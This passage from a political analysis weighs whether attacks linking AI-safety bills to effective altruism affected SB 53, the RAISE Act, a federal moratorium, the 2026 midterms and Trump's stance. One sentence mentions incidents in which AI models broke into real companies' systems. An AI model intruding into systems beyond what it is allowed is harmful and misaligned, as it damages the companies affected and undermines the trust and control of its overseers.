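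The label could have influenced Newsom through donors or advisers without appearing in his stated reasons, since he would give only reasons he was willing to defend in public. But he accepted that the risks were real and appointed the working group whose recommendations went into SB 53, which he would hardly have done if he thought a cult had invented catastrophic risk. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the vetoed bill's co-sponsors, blamed the veto on the "deep pocketed tech industry", which had money and arguments to use against the bill even without the label.

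The label did not visibly help the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove soon after Sacks had blamed warnings of job losses on effective altruist billionaires. The proposal was less unpopular among senators than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it once his compromise with Marsha Blackburn had collapsed and defeat was certain.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts that after the vote, Republican leaders failed a second time to put the idea into a bill that Congress had to pass. Trump then signed an executive order telling Sacks and another official to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Opponents of state AI laws got part of what they wanted from the president after losing twice in Congress. Sacks was already Trump's adviser and did not need the label to get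 his attention.

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and the RAISE Act in December. Supporters could say this showed that the label had failed, though opponents could reply that both laws came only after concessions. Newsom's working group and the companies' lobbyists explain much of this outcome, and nobody has shown that the label contributed to it. Utah's HB 286 died after White House officials intervened, but their one-sentence memo against the bill did not mention effective altruism.

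Counting such wins and losses would be misleading even with many more bills, because opponents of regulation have most reason to attack bills that look likely to pass. Suppose they use the label against ten such bills and ignore ten that look likely to fail. Eight of the first ten pass, and one of the second ten does. The label would then seem to help bills, even if it caused both defeats in the first group.

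### The midterms

The November 2026 elections look like a defeat for the opponents of regulation. According to Gage, the industry-funded Leading the Future network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Scott Wiener, a target of the label since SB 1047, won a seat in Congress with help from the Public First network. Every politician targeted by the populist groups Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance lost.

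But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and party explains the results much better than AI does. Gage names nine general-election candidates whom Public First supported. All four Democrats won, and all five Republicans lost except Pete Ricketts in Nebraska. She also names four candidates outside safe seats whom Leading the Future supported. The three Republicans lost, and the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, won.

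A guess that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of these 13 candidates, compared with eight for a guess that those backed by the safety network would win and those backed by the industry network would lose. The two networks backed opposing candidates in one Florida district, where the industry's Democrat beat the safety network's Republican, Scott Singer.

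The national swing against Republicans also explains most of the populist groups' perfect record. Gage counts 11 targets, but Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten politicians were Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat from Los Angeles, and his defeat is the only one that the swing plainly can't explain. Gage warns that the effects of the groups' money and the swing are hard to separate.

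Wiener's victory isn't strong evidence about the label's effect either, because he ran in San Francisco, one of the most Democratic cities in the country. Attacks from people close to Trump might even have made voters there like him more. Alex Bores's primary in Manhattan would be a poor test whatever its result, because the industry's best-known ads attacked him over Palantir rather than effective altruism.

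The elections do suggest that AI mattered more to voters than it had in June. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is far above Jain's 6%, but the questions were very different. Jain's respondents had to put AI in their top two issues, ahead of nearly every other issue, including the cost of living. The exit poll asked directly about AI and data centers together, and a voter could easily have five or six major factors.

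Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. These votes were the closest thing to a direct vote on AI companies, and Republicans and Democrats often voted the same way. But the votes had little to do with frontier-model bills or the beliefs of the movement's donors. People can oppose a data center near their homes without worrying about extinction, and hearing that effective altruists worry about it gives them no reason to support the data center.

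### Trump's change of tone

On 14 September 2026, the day Sankar's article appeared, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). By early November he had softened, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026).

Trump had become willing to admit that AI posed some danger, but he still did not support the AI safety movement's bills. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

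If the president's officials attacked effective altruism to keep guardrails off the agenda, they did not fully succeed even with him. The approaching election, the polls and the incidents in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems all gave him reasons to accept some rules for AI. The attacks may also have made it easier for him to do so, because a president who has spent weeks denouncing effective altruists can accept some rules without seeming to give in to them. That is a guess about his motives, though, and the same events would fit a president who paid no attention to the label.

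### Officials, donors and activists

Voters were probably never the label's main audience. Transformer reported in August 2026 that criticism of Humans First's ties to effective altruism was mostly limited to posts on X and private conversations in Washington. The officials' attacks in September reached more people, but the earlier criticism had circulated among people with unusual power over AI policy, including Sacks and Marc Andreessen.

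The label could stop a bill that most of a legislator's voters want, even if it changes no voter's mind. Suppose a Republican legislator has a bill to regulate AI, and 10,000 people vote in her primary. If Kremer's figure is right, about 7,700 of them want guardrails on AI. But if they resemble the voters in Jain's poll, only about 600 rank AI among their top two issues. A call from the White House, or from a donor who has heard that her bill comes from a left-wing movement, could easily worry her more than those 600 voters do. She might be wrong to worry, since Doug Fiefia won his primary easily after defying the White House over HB 286.

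Any effect on donors is harder to see, because people rarely announce that they decided not to donate. Coefficient Giving preferred that conservatives fund conservative groups, which suggests it knew its own name could be a liability on the right. But Dustin Moskovitz's donations to Democrats would have made conservatives wary of his money even if nobody had mentioned effective altruism.

The label's best-documented effect is on conservative activists. According to Transformer, the criticism helped push Humans First into its April relaunch. Trump has a record of distrusting political groups that are friendly with Democrats, so an organization that hoped to persuade him had good reason to drop its left wing. Kremer also saw practical advantages in the split.

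Humans First lost its nonpartisan coalition because of the relaunch, which its critics could count as a success. But the relaunch did not quiet them, and Transformer wrote that if anything it had inflamed their criticism. The critics also now faced an opponent led by Trump loyalists, who were planning a Tea Party-style bus tour against data centers.
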